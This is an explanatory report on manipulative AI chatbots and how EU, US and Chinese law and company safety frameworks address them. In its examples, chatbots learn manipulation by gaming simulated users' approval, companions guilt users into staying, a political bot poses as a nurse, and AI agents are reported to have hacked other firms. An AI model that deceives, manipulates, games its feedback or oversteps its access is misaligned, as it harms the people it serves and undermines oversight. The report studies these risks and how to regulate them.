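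The study compared 141 people who played the game with 133 who watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or promoted a particular hotel. The game lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If 50 in 100 people would have agreed after the video, about 37 would agree after the game. The result is imprecise (the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%), and no real money changed hands.

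The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people resist legitimate requests as well as manipulative ones. People who played it also rated their own understanding of AI higher, but these ratings didn't explain why they were harder to persuade. The game may simply have reminded them that a chatbot can be manipulative. If so, a few sentences of warning might work as well as 15 minutes of training, but the study didn't compare the two.

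## Laws and company rules against manipulation

Operators who want to mislead people have little reason to adopt any of these defences voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies to both providers, which develop systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

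Much of the manipulation that researchers have documented would probably fall outside the ban, because nobody could show that it was likely to cause serious harm.

### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. The original proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final version of the first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

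1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

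The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice. The other two kinds matter more for chatbots. Under the European Commission's reading, a system can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human had bad intentions. It can qualify if it learned manipulation from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval did. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions. It can apply to influence that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip isn't exempt just because the user recognises it.

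Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors generally don't count as deceptive, as long as the company warns users about them, has safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive settings such as health and elections.

For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique would probably impair the judgement of an average person in the group affected. If the manipulation is highly personalised, it can consider a particular individual instead. It doesn't have to prove that anyone's decision changed. The Court of Justice has held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. By analogy, a shopping assistant that never lies could still fail this part of the test.

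The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but the Act doesn't define "significant". The European Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects build up. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify as significant. The Commission also advises authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

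The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision, since people in these groups may already have been less able to protect themselves.

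Debt and temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, so a case about exploiting it would have to rely on the first ban. The second ban might protect a customer deep in debt from the customer-service models that put extra pressure on people who mentioned money worries or distress. Distress alone would not qualify a customer for that protection.

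### A coach, a companion and a political bot

Three imagined systems show where the test is clear and where it isn't. The first is a fitness coach that falsely tells users they walk less than their friends. The second is a companion that pleads with adults to stay whenever they say goodbye. The third is a political bot that poses as a local nurse and argues for a party in online discussions.

| System | Prohibited kind of technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
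|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness coach | Yes, deception | Possibly | Unlikely, unless it encourages dangerous exercise |
| Companion | Probably, by exploiting guilt | Doubtful for one goodbye, more plausible over months | Unclear for adults |
| Political bot | Yes, a false identity | Possibly | Unclear, unless it incites violence or causes similar harm |

Although the coach lies to its users, it would probably be legal under Article 5 because a little more walking does most people good. The European Commission reaches a similar conclusion about a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to their health is large.

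It takes the opposite view about a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result and the provider has done nothing to prevent it, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. A coach whose step targets suit almost everyone but harm a few people with eating disorders falls between these examples. Whether the ban applies would depend on whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what precautions it took, such as asking about eating disorders or capping the targets.

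Companion apps are harder to judge. In the European Commission's examples, a companion app can use a human-like manner to make itself more engaging, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. But an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent can fall under the ban if this may lead to harm such as suicidal behaviour.

Pleading with users to stay falls in between. A needy reply that delays someone by less than half a minute, as in the farewell experiment, hardly causes significant harm. The same plea every night for a year might, since psychological harm can accumulate, but no experiment has tested this. The answer would be clearer if the companion threatened to kill itself, or if the user were a child. The second ban covers children, and the European Commission warns about companions that foster unhealthy attachment in them.

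The political bot's false identity is clearly deceptive, but it is hard to say what harm it does. The guidelines mention broader harm to society, but mainly as something that adds to physical, psychological or financial harm. A voter who switches to another legal party has not obviously suffered any of these. An authority might argue that thousands of deceived voters amount to significant harm to a group, but the Court of Justice would have to accept a broad reading of a provision that the European Commission wants authorities to read narrowly. A bot that incited violence against a minority would be a much easier case.

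Both bans therefore require process harm and serious outcome harm. Serious outcome harm is hard to test for in advance. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, research ethics rule out causing real harm to participants, so experiments can only measure milder effects. An authority would have to infer serious harm from those effects or wait for evidence from real users.

### Other EU laws with a lower bar

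Other laws ban some of what Article 5 permits. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices even if they don't cause significant harm. If the companion is a paid service, a consumer authority could argue that its pleas pressure people into keeping their subscriptions. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans interface designs that deceive or manipulate users.

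Under the EU's rules on political advertising, anyone who uses personal data to target online advertisements must have collected the data from the people concerned and have their explicit consent to use it this way. They can't use profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. A bot that guessed people's politics from their old posts, as the Zurich researchers' system did on Reddit, could break these rules if its comments counted as political advertising, but it is uncertain whether comments from a supposedly ordinary user would.

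In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million under data protection law for failings that included inadequate age checks and processing personal data without a proper legal basis. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

### Emotion recognition

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use a webcam to check whether staff look bored, but a shop may analyse its customers' faces.

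Customers still have some protection. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must generally tell people about it no later than their first encounter with it. From December 2027, such systems will also have to meet the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI. One of the European Commission's examples of manipulation is secretly using emotion recognition to offer people higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, though Article 5 would apply only if the harm were significant.

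The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover inferences from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. A chatbot that infers a customer's distress from the words "I can't cope any more" isn't using emotion recognition in this legal sense. The Act therefore regulates cameras and microphones more strictly than text, although chatbots in experiments so far have changed people's minds without either.

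### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties in detail.

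Article 50 is much easier to apply to the political bot than Article 5. The bot's creator has presumably built it to hide that it is an AI, and an authority wouldn't have to prove that the bot harmed anyone. But the authority would first have to find the creator, and it would be unlikely to collect a fine from a foreign intelligence service.

Disclosure would change little for the companion and the coach, because their users already know that they are talking to software, and AI labels didn't make messages less persuasive in experiments. Warnings worked better when they revealed the chatbot's goal, but Article 50 doesn't require this. An airline whose assistant secretly promotes vouchers could comply with Article 50 by telling customers that the assistant is an AI. However, the European Commission describes explaining a system's objectives as a feature of lawful persuasion, so a company that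 hides them may find it harder to defend itself under Article 5.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's provisions take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed some of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities, and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
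| 2 August 2026 | The duties to disclose chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August; new bans on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for emotion recognition and several other uses |

National authorities enforce most of these rules. Under the amended Act, however, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority would normally remain responsible for an independent companion app that runs on another company's model.

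The AI Office is responsible for ChatGPT on the first ground, and probably on the second too. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services subject to closer scrutiny, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports. These very large services must assess and reduce the risks their design poses to society, including those from deliberate manipulation of the service. They normally have four months to comply, so OpenAI has until about the end of December.

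No authority appears to have announced a penalty under either manipulation ban by early December 2026, almost two years after the bans took effect. The first big test of the Act concerns hacking, not manipulation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an inquiry involving OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the AI Office is investigating the two companies after their AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this.

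The lack of penalties doesn't show that companies are complying. Many countries were slow to appoint the authorities responsible for enforcement, and a person who has been manipulated may never realise they have something to complain about.

### Companion laws in the United States and China

The EU has a general ban on manipulation that also covers AI companions. Some US states and China have written rules specifically for companions, which list what operators must do.

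California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

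An earlier version of the bill also targeted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The version they passed doesn't stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay, as long as the user knows it is an AI.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires that users of all ages be told, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human.

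Washington State's HB 2225 (2026) targets AI companions that simulate distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation.

China's internet regulator proposed more extensive rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making emotional dependence a design goal or using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It would also require them to watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion.

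| | California | New York | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders during long sessions | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours | After two hours |
| Suicidal users | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Leaving the conversation | No specific rule | No specific rule | The service must stop promptly when asked |
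| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people harmed | State attorney general | Regulators |

The Chinese draft's rule on leaving is the simplest answer to the farewell problem. An inspector could test compliance by typing "I want to stop now", without having to prove that the reply caused harm or even that it was manipulative. But the rule covers little else. A companion could obey it and still send the user a guilt-inducing message the next morning.

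The duty to detect dependence also requires the provider to monitor users' emotions closely. A system that identifies dependent users to protect them could also help the provider sell them something.

### The EU's Code of Practice

AI developers have their own rules, partly in response to the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks developers who follow it must always consider, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

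The Code addresses strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, with particular emphasis on long conversations and influence that people can't detect. A tool for running thousands of political bots would fit this description well, but a companion chatbot that pleads with its users might not, even if it seriously harmed a few of them.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers concern the developer's own duties and don't make it responsible for everything a customer does with the model.

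### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A model reaches the framework's "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

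The studies by Akbulut and colleagues expand on the tests behind that assessment. They show that a company can measure manipulation in experiments with people before deciding how to release a model. But the critical level depends on expected harm in the world, and there is no agreed formula for estimating that harm from results such as the share of participants who chose a riskier fund. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the critical level.

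The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for leaving a persuasion threshold out of the framework. The harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and the same ability can promote a conspiracy theory or debunk one. OpenAI's investigations have also exposed influence operations, but only after people had started misusing its models. Without a threshold, an unusually persuasive new model wouldn't automatically trigger extra safeguards before its release.

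OpenAI's behaviour rules are in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company retired much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

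Several of these values count against manipulation, but they can conflict when a business and its customer want different things. If an airline tells its assistant to promote vouchers, the airline's intentions are clear, but honesty and human agency are reasons to tell the passenger about the refund. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost always refused to pursue such goals in the customer-service experiment. This kind of behaviour, which outsiders can test, matters more than published principles.

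### Rosenberg's proposed ban

Writing for the think tank CEPA, Rosenberg argues that regulators should at least stop AI systems "from using real-time human feedback for persuasive purposes". This would cover both what people say and the emotions they show. He complains that the AI Act addresses only peripheral parts of the problem, for example by limiting biometric sensing.

His proposal is attractive because nobody would have to prove significant harm. A regulator could act against a system because of how it was built, before it had hurt anyone. The ban would also apply to the companion and the political bot whenever they used a person's replies to choose their next appeal.

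It would also apply to the fitness coach, even an honest one. A coach that asks why someone missed Tuesday's run and then suggests a shorter route is using their reaction to persuade them. So is a chatbot that listens to someone's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and answers them one by one. Replying to objections is part of rational persuasion, and a chatbot that couldn't do it could only repeat a fixed message.

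An exemption for goals the user has chosen would allow the coach, but not the debunking chatbot, whose users didn't set out to lose their beliefs. A broader exemption could allow any goal that the operator discloses and the user accepts. The law would then mostly ban hidden goals. That may be a better target, because the feedback ban wouldn't stop a shopping assistant from steering people just by saying less about the alternatives, or a chatbot from overwhelming people with claims it had prepared in advance.

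Rosenberg could reply that it is better to act before companies build businesses around reading people's reactions, even if reading them adds little persuasive power today. The argument is strongest for faces and voices, because few useful services need to watch people's expressions to persuade them, so a ban limited to those cues would do little harm. An exemption could protect services such as physiotherapy coaching, where a camera checks how the patient is moving.

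Manipulation would still be hard to prove. Suppose a customer hesitates and the chatbot offers a discount. It may have detected the hesitation, or it may offer everyone a discount at that point, and the transcript would look the same either way. An investigator would need the chatbot's instructions, a record of the data it received and details of what its developers trained it to achieve.

Under the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can now order companies to give it access to their systems, explain how those systems work and keep relevant records. It could use that access to rerun a conversation with a different customer's reactions and check whether the sales pitch changed.
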